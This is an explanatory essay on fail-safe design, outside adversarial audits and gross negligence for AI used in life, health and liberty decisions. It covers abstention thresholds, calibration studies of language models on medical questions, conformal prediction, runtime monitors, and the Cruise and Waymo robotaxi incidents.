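# Fail-safe design, outside adversarial audits and gross negligence for AI in decisions about life, health and liberty

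## What do fail-safe design, adversarial audit and gross negligence mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now steer cars, match faces from security cameras against police files, sort claims for public benefits and help doctors read scans. Their errors can kill or injure someone, jail the wrong person or stop a family's income. Three older ideas bear on such errors. Fail-safe design, which comes from engineering, means building a system so that when a part fails, the system goes to the condition that does the least harm. An outside adversarial audit is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail, carried out by people who neither built it nor answer to those who did. Gross negligence is a legal term for a lack of care far more serious than an ordinary lapse.

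After almost any disaster, people ask what those responsible knew and what they could have done about it. An audit report is evidence about what they knew, and a workable fallback is evidence about what they could have done.

### Failing safe and failing operational

The air brake on a freight train is a standard example of fail-safe design. A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train. *Two-Way End-of-Train Telemetry Devices* (1997), a rule from the US Federal Railroad Administration, explains that a fall in pressure applies the brakes and a rise releases them. The driver therefore brakes by letting air out. If a hose bursts, the air escapes and the train brakes without anyone touching a control.

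The same document exists because of a failure that this design does not cover. If something blocks the pipe, the fall in pressure cannot travel past the blockage, and the cars behind it roll on without braking. In February 1996 a freight train derailed on a steep descent at Cajon Pass in California, and two of its crew died. While the investigation was still open, it appeared to the regulator that the crew could have avoided the derailment if they had been able to start an emergency stop from the rear of the train. The regulator later required radio devices for that purpose on many freight trains. "Fail-safe" always means fail-safe against some particular failure, which for the air brake is a leak and not a blockage.

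A train or lift can be made safe by stopping it, but an aircraft in flight has to stay operational long enough to land at a diversion airport, as Koopman and Wagner point out in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*. Engineers call such a system fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a part fails, perhaps at a reduced level, because stopping would itself be dangerous. The aircraft's propulsion as a whole has to continue, but a single engine may stop, even though people often give the engine as the example of a fail-operational system. The certification rule CS 25.903, in a document from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), requires designers to isolate the engines from one another, so that the failure of one neither prevents the others from running safely nor forces the crew to act at once. In many cases the rule also requires a means of stopping one engine in flight.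 More generally, Koopman and Wagner write that aircraft consist largely of parts that shut down when they fail, with enough spares for the aircraft to keep working.

Cars fall in between. Koopman and Wagner note that a stalled engine is usually harmless but is a serious problem for a driver joining a fast road with no shoulder. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI. If the software that a robot vacuum cleaner uses to recognise its surroundings goes wrong, switching it off is enough, but a moving driverless vehicle with a similar fault may need to slow down gradually and send out warning signals to stay safe.

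A system's safe state is the condition it goes to when people can no longer trust it to act. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) uses a stricter vocabulary for vehicles, taken from Stolte and colleagues. They call a faulty system "fail-degraded" if it still does its job below its normal standard, and "fail-unsafe" if it cannot keep to a safe state at all. They also distinguish a safe state from a "minimal risk condition", which may still carry more risk than people accept. For example, a car that stops in a live motorway lane because it could not reach the shoulder may have reduced the risk as far as it could, but few people would call it safe.

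Some AI systems only give answers and control no machinery. Their equivalent of stopping is abstention, which means giving no answer when the chance of error is too high and passing the case to someone or something else. Passing it to a person introduces the problem of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

A fallback also needs a trigger, and a faulty computer often keeps producing wrong output with no outward sign. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks the system as it runs and overrides it when it crosses a limit. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends such "guards" for tasks where answers are hard to find but easy to check. It compares this to monitoring an animal's health, which a keeper can do from temperature, breathing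 and heart rate without fully understanding the animal's insides.

### The conditions a system was built for

A system can also do harm when no part of it has failed. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes a vehicle going so fast that, although its software correctly detects a person ahead, the brakes cannot stop it in the distance left.

Engineers deal with part of this problem by writing down the conditions in which a system is designed to function, called its operational design domain. The term comes from driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, takes its definition from the vehicle engineers' standard SAE J3016 and lists limits of weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road type. If a system designed for dry motorways in daylight performs badly in snow at night, someone has used it outside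 its domain, and the poor performance does not make it defective.

Aviation has taken up the idea too. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a domain for software that spots objects in the sky. Specialists supplied scenarios meant to cover every condition the system would meet, including the type of drone, the birds, the landscape and the position of the sun.

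A description of medical software should also include its intended purpose. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to assume a tool built to inform the management of patients can reliably drive it. A doctor may weigh a risk score along with the examination and blood tests. If the hospital uses the score alone to decide who gets a bed, the software is being used for a different purpose, even though the code, patients and scanner are the same.

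### Who audits, and what an adversarial test adds

A system's maker, a customer or an outsider can examine it, and transport has examples of each. Koopman and Wagner report that government buyers of railway equipment hold suppliers to international safety standards and often have independent consultants oversee the work. New aircraft designs need a government certificate before they carry paying passengers. Carmakers' practices varied widely when Koopman and Wagner wrote, and only some companies used external safety auditors.

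Independence comes in degrees. An engineer from another department is somewhat independent of the people who wrote the code. An outside firm is more independent, but it still has a reason to please the maker, which hires it and can dismiss it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that in critical engineering, how independent the checkers must be depends on how much harm the system could do.

A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets listed legal or technical requirements, and either the maker or an outside body may carry it out. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues) proposes this kind of check for life-critical AI, modelled on financial auditing. Auditors would check whether the operator had assessed the risks beforehand, whether the system kept a record like an aircraft's flight recorder, and whether it obeyed local law. They would record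 either compliance or non-compliance with each rule. This is practical because two competent auditors should reach the same verdict, and a court or an insurer can use it.

A list's weakness is that it covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that missed a hazard. Their worst example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved MCAS, an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down. The developers had not dealt with the chance that the single sensor feeding it would fail. An auditor whose list also omitted that sensor could have marked every item as satisfied.

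Adversarial testers start with a harm, such as a missed tumour or the identification of the wrong man, and look for what would make the system cause it. They then try possible causes, such as blurred images, an unusual patient, a scanner of another make or a user who is trying to cheat. Software companies often call this red-teaming and have their own staff do it, so adversarial testers need not be outsiders. Using a list doesn't rule out adversarial testing either, since Falco and colleagues themselves call for stress tests where nobody can define in advance all the situations a system may meet.

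Nobody yet understands in detail how a large machine-learning model arrives at its output, so testers have to probe it from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that red-teaming and similar methods "deliver very low confidence" in safety. Testers who find no failures may have looked in the wrong places. Finding a failure is much more informative, and it also matters legally because whoever receives the report knows about the failure from that day on.

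### The ladder of fault

Law in many countries grades blame by a person's state of mind and by how far their conduct fell short of what was required. The usual starting point is the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person or professional would have done in the same situation.

A hospital uses AI software at night to sort head scans. Scans with signs of bleeding go to the radiologist at once, and the rest wait until morning. Then the scanner's manufacturer changes the way it processes images. The software, whose developers had only the old kind of image to work with, begins to miss some bleeds. Three weeks later, a man with a bleed waits until morning and dies.

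Suppose the scanner company told nobody. The hospital had tested the software before buying it and every quarter since, and the next test was a month away. A careful hospital would have done the same, so the death is an accident on the hospital's part.

In another version of this case, the scanner company had written to the hospital about the change and advised it to recheck any software that used the images, but a technician overlooked the letter. A reasonable hospital would have acted on it. This is ordinary negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm.

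Another version of the case adds repeated warnings. In the three weeks before the death, radiologists sent the manager in charge five written reports of bleeds that the software had missed. Each had "patient safety" in the subject line, and she opened none of them. She could have switched the sorting off and had the scans read in order of arrival. This version is a candidate for gross negligence because she had many warnings, the danger was death and the remedy was simple.

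Suppose the manager opens the reports and understands that a patient may well die, but leaves the sorting on to avoid paying a second radiologist for the night shift. She is then reckless, because she goes ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. If she leaves it on because she wants a patient to die, she acts with intent, the most serious level of fault, which software failures will seldom involve.

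The man, the software and the missed bleed are the same in every version. Only the information available to people at the hospital and what they did with it differ. In real law, the levels of fault are less clearly separated. Many legal systems tie gross negligence to conscious disregard of danger, and a court using such a test might find only ordinary negligence where the five reports went unopened, and gross negligence where the manager read them. Courts also judge each party's negligence separately, so the scanner company that told nobody may have been negligent even in the version where the hospital is blameless.

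The degree of fault can greatly affect how much a defendant has to pay. Ordinary negligence generally leads to compensation for the loss. In some places, more serious fault can add punitive damages, which a court awards to punish and deter. Under strict liability, a person harmed by a defective product or by certain dangerous activities can recover compensation without proving that anyone was at fault.

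### What sets decisions about life, health and liberty apart

Most software errors, such as a bad film recommendation, waste time or a little money. An error in a decision about life, health or liberty can do severe and irreversible harm to someone who had little say in the decision.

Engineers accept lower failure rates when a failure would do more harm. For transport systems that carry people, Koopman and Wagner give a round figure of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous running. They allow less severe fatal accidents, such as a crash of a single car, about a hundred times as often. These figures count deaths but leave out harms such as wrongful arrests and stopped benefits, which can also wreck a life.

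Some of these harms are irreversible, and Bloomfield and Rushby ask designers to separate them from losses that people can recover from at a tolerable cost. Death is the clearest example, but losses of liberty and income are also less reversible than they look. Release from jail does not restore the time lost or a job that has gone to someone else, and paying overdue benefits does not undo an eviction. This affects what counts as failing safe. Face-matching software can fail safe by reporting no match when its output is doubtful. A benefits system that stops paying whenever its output is doubtful fails in the harmful direction, so it may need to be fail-operational, like the aircraft.

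The people at risk usually have not chosen the system. An unconscious patient does not choose the software that reads the scan, a pedestrian does not choose the car, and a suspect does not choose the police force's face search. They cannot read the manual or switch to another system. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the acceptable level of risk as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They report one judgement that a death from an autonomous vehicle is a hundred times less tolerable than a death from an accident that a human driver started.

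### A proposal that joins the three ideas

Under the proposal, anyone who uses AI for decisions about life, health or liberty should build in a fallback, let outsiders try to break the system, and act on what they find. If an organisation skips these steps or ignores the findings, and someone suffers serious harm as a result, the law should treat the failure as gross negligence.

The invented hospital received no warning letter, but an outside audit might have warned it, and it could already fall back on reading scans in order of arrival. Train brakes offer a real parallel, though one involving a regulator rather than a court. In 1986 the Federal Railroad Administration declined to require devices that let a driver apply the brakes starting from the rear of the train, partly because nobody sold them and it saw no proven need. By the time of its 1997 rule, several manufacturers sold the devices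 and the agency had counted 26 accidents they might have prevented, so leaving them off had become much harder to excuse.

The hardest case for the proposal is an organisation that never commissions an audit and so never learns of the danger. Where the law requires conscious disregard, a court may find none. People disagree about whether skipping the audit should itself count as gross negligence. No known legal system treats a missing fallback or a missing outside audit as gross negligence in itself. At present, either can at most be evidence that a court weighs with the rest.

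## How can an AI system detect that it is failing and stop in time?

Software that gives answers, such as a diagnosis or a face match, usually switches to a fallback when the estimated chance of a wrong answer is too high. If the software controls a car or a drug pump, a runtime monitor can also check speeds, distances or doses.

### When handing over is cheaper than answering

Suppose a hospital's software reads scans and can pass any of them to a radiologist. Passing a scan on counts as a loss of 1 unit, for the radiologist's time and the delay, and a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 20. If the chance that the software is wrong about a scan is p, the average loss from answering is 20 × p. The software should therefore pass the scan on when 20 × p is more than 1, which means when p is more than 5%.

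C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970. A system should hand a case over when the probability of an error exceeds the penalty for handing over divided by the penalty for an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in terms of the most probable answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for handing over, the system should hand over when that answer's probability is 1 − c or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c at 0.2. The system answers yes when the probability of a yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and hands over in between. It answers yes at both 88% and 96%, so its estimate only has to fall on the correct side of each threshold.

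People have to decide how much harm to assign to each outcome. If a missed bleed counts as 200 units of harm instead of 20, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and software that is 99% sure must still hand over because its 1% chance of being wrong is above the threshold. The harm assigned to handing over should also include the chance that the radiologist gets the scan wrong.

Chow assumed that the system has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did badly when the estimates were far off. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data.

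The hospital can partly avoid this problem by using the software's confidence only to rank the scans. Suppose the software is wrong on 60 of 1,000 scans with known diagnoses, or 6%. If it diagnoses only the 800 scans on which it is most confident, it makes 16 errors, or 2%, and if it diagnoses only the top 500, it makes 5, or 1%. Plotting the error rate against the share of scans diagnosed gives a risk-coverage curve. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat, and the software would still be wrong on 6% of the top 500.

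The curve also shows where to stop. At the costs above, answering every scan costs 60 × 20 = 1,200 units. Answering 800 costs 520, made up of 320 for errors and 200 for handovers, and answering 500 costs 600. Answering 800 therefore has the lowest total of the three. This fits Chow's rule, because the software is wrong on 22% of the 200 least certain scans, far above the 5% threshold, but on under 4% of the next 300.

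### Whether 95% sure means 95% right

An AI system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right. For example, answers given at 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. To measure calibration, testers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

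*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compared how certain six language models said they were with how often they were right. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. A second prompt asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. GPT-5 got 91.1% of the questions right, with an average gap of 6.3 percentage points between certainty and accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest gap, 6.0 points, with 88.6% right. Gemini 2.5 got 90.4% right, but its gap was 9.4 points. GPT-4o's gap was 12.7 points. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures describe the technology of 2025.

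Even the smallest of these gaps is larger than the 5% threshold in the scan example, so a hospital could not safely apply that threshold to a model's stated confidence. The gap also varied by subject, from 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of that spread may be chance, but a hospital that used one cut-off for every department would probably let through more confident errors in some than in others.

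A language model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its answer. Another measure of confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer while generating it. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared the two on 2,487 US medical exam questions, using a score on which 0 is perfect. The probabilities scored better for every model, but GPT-4o's scores were close, at 0.09 for the probabilities and 0.10 for stated confidence. Some companies do not give users access to these probabilities.

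Ranking by stated confidence fails too if nearly every answer gets a high score. *Performance of the Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models on 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam. DeepSeek V3 rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 199 of its 202 right answers and 33 of its 35 wrong ones. A rule that handed over every answer rated below 8 would have caught two of the 35 errors.

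### Giving a language model the option to decline

Developers can also let the model answer "I can't tell". In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 2,000 medical questions. They asked each question with and without its most important fact, and offered an option to abstain in half of the versions. For most models, offering the option raised measured uncertainty more than removing the fact did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode on.

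People also reviewed 49 of the questions with a missing fact and judged that a clinician should decline to answer 38 of them. The models, all from the Qwen family, abstained on 5 of those 38, and on 2 others where they had no need to. The sample is too small to establish the true rate precisely, but 5 out of 38 is far from adequate.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the right answer in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 19.2%. The test is a little unfair, because the questions still contained all the clinical facts and lacked only the right answer, so a model might reasonably have picked the closest remaining option.

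For GPT-5, an outside confidence threshold would have caught far more errors than the option to decline did. GPT-5 chose a wrong answer on 404 of the 500 questions, but gave a confidence above 80% for only 93 of those answers. An outside rule that rejected anything at or below 80% would have stopped the other 311. For GPT-4o, the same rule would have stopped only about 95 of 309 wrong answers. The rule would probably also have blocked many of GPT-5's right answers, since its average confidence on the unaltered questions was about 81%.

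### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction lets the software list several possible answers instead of one, and sets the length of the lists so that they contain the true answer often enough. For example, developers could rank 99 past scans with confirmed diagnoses by the probability that the software gave to the true diagnosis, from highest to lowest. If that probability is 15% for the 90th scan, the software will from then on list every diagnosis to which it gives at least 15%.

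The guarantee comes from counting. If the next scan comes from the same mix of patients and machines as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, the software assigns the true diagnosis a probability of at least 15%, which puts it on the list. The list therefore has a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis however bad the software's probabilities are, though bad probabilities make the list longer.

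The software can then act on a list with one entry and pass the case to a person if the list has several entries or none. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) advises against relying on this, because the 90% guarantee applies to all the lists together and not to the one-entry lists alone. In a test for a single disease, the software could list both "ill" and "healthy" for 90% of patients and give only the wrong answer for the other 10%. It would meet the 90% target even though every one-entry list was wrong.

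An average can also hide poor results for one group. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients, they still meet a 90% target overall. In their own test on skin images, the lists included the correct diagnosis more often than the target rate for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma.

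Other methods do limit the error rate among the cases that a system answers. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, applied one with a 15% limit to medical exam questions on which a small language model had given the same answer eight times. The system answered about 55% of these questions. Of those answers, 9.0% were wrong, which is within the limit but well above the 5% threshold in the scan example.

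All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling old and new cases together would make no difference. It fails when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when developers calibrate a car's detector on dry streets and the car then drives in winter. It can also fail when a disease becomes more or less common, even if every image looks the same as before.

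*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example. Eniolade trained five models to detect kidney disease on records from a hospital in India, then ran them on 97 patients from Boston. The models' lists of possible answers were meant to contain the truth for 90% of patients. They did so for 80–98% of the Indian test patients but only 21–25% of those in Boston. One model listed only one answer for each Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them. That is exactly the share who had the disease, so it would have scored the same by calling everyone ill. Eniolade meant this as a stress test, and it was harsh because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and he filled them in with typical Indian values.

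Smaller changes do less damage. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) tested pancreatic cancer software on a new group of patients and got about 85% against a target of 95%, even after a statistical correction for the change. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several corrections, including giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones and continually adjusting the threshold as results arrive. The second works only if someone finds out the true diagnoses fairly soon.

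The most dependable repair is to recalibrate with local cases. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) did this with 1,000 blood-cell images from a new source and reached 90.2% against a target of 90%. Recalibrating can also make the software much less useful. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* (2026), it raised one model's coverage at a new site from 75% to 95% but cut the share of eye scans that got a single answer from 95% to 21%, so nearly four in five would have gone to a person.

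### Inputs unlike the training data

Software that classifies chest X-rays will still return a probability of pneumonia, perhaps a high one, if someone gives it a knee X-ray. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch such inputs before anyone uses the answer. In a common design, the software turns each image into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. If the distance is too great, the system rejects the image.

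Developers can set the detector's cut-off so that, say, 95% of familiar images pass, but they have no complete collection of unfamiliar ones to test it on. False alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If 10 scans in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 9 of them will also reject 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are then real, and staff may start to ignore them. The measured distance from familiar images may also not match medical importance, so a hospital's logo in the corner may set off the alarm while a slight blur that hides a small bleed passes.

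A change across a whole batch of cases is easier to notice. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (2025) compared 789 lymphoma samples from an outside source with the original data. If both sets came from the same source, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The ordinary model misclassified 129 of the outside samples, and the conformal version marked 112 of those as uncertain. How much this would help a clinic depends on how many correct results it also marked as uncertain. In the invented hospital whose scanner company changed its image processing, a weekly comparison of new scans with the original data might have revealed the change well before the next quarterly test.

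A sudden rise in abstentions is another warning, and detecting it requires no confirmed diagnoses. *The dashboard says "perfect"* (2026) reports on software that detects network attacks. When its developers ran it on data from a different year, its coverage fell from 90% to between 15% and 38%. The abstention rate, normally about 10%, rose to between 42% and 85%, which any operator would notice. Eniolade's kidney models show that this warning can fail to appear. Two of the five gave a single answer for at least 99% of the Boston patients, so their abstention rate would have looked normal.

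### A simple monitor with a simple backup

For machines that move, engineers can use the Simplex architecture, which does not depend on the AI's confidence. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a basic controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second. The monitor takes in a few measurements, such as speed and distance, and its only output is which controller is in charge.

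The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent the harm. Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the backup simply brakes. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A half-second delay before the brakes take hold adds 10 metres. The monitor must therefore hand over control before the clear road ahead shrinks below 50 metres, even if the network seems to be driving well.

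On ice the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 110 metres to stop. A monitor that still used the figure for a dry road would switch 60 metres too late. The other common weakness is in the monitor's measurements. If it gets its distances from the same camera software that failed to see the pedestrian, it will miss the pedestrian too, so it needs its own sensor, such as radar.

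Bloomfield and Rushby call the region in which a system stays safe its viability domain, and add that a second monitor can watch the first. In 2024 they reported that the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they had examined did not mention such designs. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the AI model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

A drug pump can have a maximum dose, whatever the software recommends, but no equally simple check can determine whether a scan shows a tumour, because any program that could do so reliably would be doing the diagnosis itself. Diagnostic systems therefore depend heavily on abstention.

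Even a diagnostic system can enforce its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. A short program checks each case against a list of limits beforehand and rejects any case outside them. For a scan, the limits might cover the patient's age and the scanner's make and software version, which image files usually record. In the invented hospital, a rule that stopped the sorting whenever the software version changed could have prevented the death without estimating confidence, if the scanner company had given the new processing a new version number.

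Enforcement works only for conditions that the system can detect and that someone has listed. A car can read its position from a map, but it may not detect black ice until it begins to slide. A car may also leave its domain while moving, for example by driving into fog, and then it needs enough warning to reach a safe state, whereas a scan can wait for a radiologist.

### Two detectors and the causes they share

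Designers can duplicate detectors, as aircraft designers duplicate critical parts. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses 5% of pedestrians, and brakes if either one detects a person. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss only 0.25% of pedestrians (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as low sun, that blinds both at once. Both detectors then miss the same 0.5% of pedestrians. The remaining misses, 4.5% for each detector, are still independent and coincide 0.045 × 0.045 ≈ 0.2% of the time. In total, both detectors miss about 0.7% of pedestrians, nearly three times as many as in the first calculation.

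Adding a third detector hardly helps if the same cause blinds it too. Three independent detectors would miss about 0.01%, but three that share the cause would miss about 0.51%. The 0.5% remains until the designers remove that cause, for instance by replacing a camera with a radar. Extra detectors also cause more false alarms. If each one triggers braking on 1% of empty roads, two independent ones do so on almost 2%.

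A similar problem arises when developers ask a language model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of reliability, because the model can repeat the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues drew eight answers to each question from one small model. All eight agreed on 746 questions from a US medical exam collection, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of these. If each answer had independently had a 25% chance of being wrong, all eight would have been wrong on about 15 questions in a million. On a harder set of questions for experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

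They then searched for documents that contradicted each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. Across three exam collections, the majority answer changed for 14–27% of the wrong answers and 3–6% of the right ones. A change was therefore a useful warning, but the check missed roughly three-quarters or more of the shared errors.

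## What should the system fall back to, and can a person be the fallback?

A monitor that catches a failure in time still needs a fallback to switch to. A car on an empty road can brake. Software that searches head scans for bleeding has no fallback that easy, because if it stops raising alerts, staff may assume that the patients are well.

### When a missing alert is the danger

In the invented hospital, scans without signs of bleeding wait until morning. Suppose a patient moves during the scan and the image is too blurred for the software to read. If the software raises no alert, the scan waits with the normal ones. The safe state for a triage tool is therefore to put unreadable scans at the front of the queue. If 3 of the night's 100 scans are unreadable, the radiologist has 3 more to look at, which is little extra work compared with the harm of leaving a bleed until morning.

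Escalation works only while staff can keep up with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Staff who followed up every alert would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Further alerts for every doubtful patient would have added to that workload. A triage tool should at least mark unreadable cases differently from suspected illness.

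A screening programme usually has days to respond, so its software can request a repeat of an unreadable image or refer it to a specialist. Sánchez reports a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its answers on the spot. It detected 87.2% of the people with disease and cleared 90.7% of those without. If a system like this passes an unreadable photograph as healthy, the patient may go untreated until the next screening. Developers can also make such a tool look more accurate than it is by excluding unreadable images from the results.

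Some evidence suggests that people treat a missing alert as an all-clear. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the software failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% alone and 39% with the software. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in a clinic. Designers still have a reason to label an unread image "not assessed" rather than leave it blank.

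### The Cruise pull-over of October 2023

A car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash, so Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, programmed its cars to decide after a collision whether to stay put or pull over.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), and she survived with severe injuries.

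The car was carrying out a fallback, which Luu calls a "minimal risk condition" pullover in notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report to Cruise's board. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car chose its response based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car therefore had to understand the crash to respond safely, and it had misunderstood it. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

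Luu notes that Cruise had programmed the car to move as much as 100 feet (30 metres). It stopped early because one wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, and the car's systems attributed the uneven wheel speeds to a broken sensor. The remote staff who were supposed to help connected only after the car had moved one or two car lengths. At a top speed of 7.7 mph (12 km/h), the whole movement probably lasted only a few seconds.

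The calculation for handing over a scan also applies here. If standing in a lane counts as 1 unit of harm and dragging a trapped person counts as 1,000, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 1,000. We can't assume the chance is that low when the car has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. A simpler rule would keep the car still after any collision with a person until a human had checked. Cruise says the car misclassified the crash as a side impact with a pedestrian, but it had still detected a collision with a person, which is all this rule requires.

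Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles because, according to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2023), extra movement after a crash could injure someone or cause another crash. Cruise's handling of the news did separate damage. Luu notes that by the morning after the crash, the company's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. That day, employees showed state and federal regulators video of the crash over a faulty internet connection but did not mention the dragging. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

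### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds, and the outage caused so many requests at once that they backed up. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening.

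Suppose a fleet normally makes 60 requests an hour, and each takes a remote worker one minute. Two workers can handle that easily. If a power cut raises the number to 600, they can answer at most 120 in the first hour, which leaves 480 waiting.

The power cut increased the need for human help and made that help harder to reach, because it knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports both failures and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could become obstacles in an earthquake, flood or fire. A single cause can disable many cars at once, much as low sun blinds both pedestrian detectors. A company that bases its staffing on an ordinary day assumes that its cars will run into trouble independently of one another.

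A stop that is safe for one car can cause problems when many cars do it. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may have to move certain cars before the rest, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

During the blackout, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company later began a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. If the update lets a car cross more dark signals without human help, the car will be more fail-operational and depend less on a person.

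### Free, or paid, until someone has checked

When software links a person to a crime or marks a benefit claim as fraudulent, the organisation using it can act at once and let the person appeal. This has led to wrongful arrests and wrongly stopped benefits. The organisation can instead leave the person free, or keep paying the benefit, until a human has checked the evidence.

Wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than wrongly making one, which favours paying until a claim has been checked. Suppose software marks 1,000 claims as fraudulent and is right about 300 of them. Each claim is worth $500 a month, and checking takes a month. Paying everyone gives $150,000 to people who are not entitled to it, while stopping every payment withholds $350,000 from people who are. The money also matters more to a family that needs it for rent than to the state. If losing it is ten times worse for the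 family, stopping payments before checking makes sense only when more than about 91% of the marked claims are fraudulent.

Continuing payments until the case is checked also puts the work on the agency, which holds the records and can find out what the software used. The claimant may not have the records or any way to find out. An agency that is still paying has a reason to check quickly because delay costs it money, and it loses that reason once it stops the payments.

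The strongest objections concern harm to other people. If a tool warns that a child is in danger, leaving the family alone may be as risky as leaving an unreadable scan until morning. A violent suspect may escape or attack someone before the check is finished. Claimants may also have to pay back money they have already spent, and organised fraudsters can exploit the delay.

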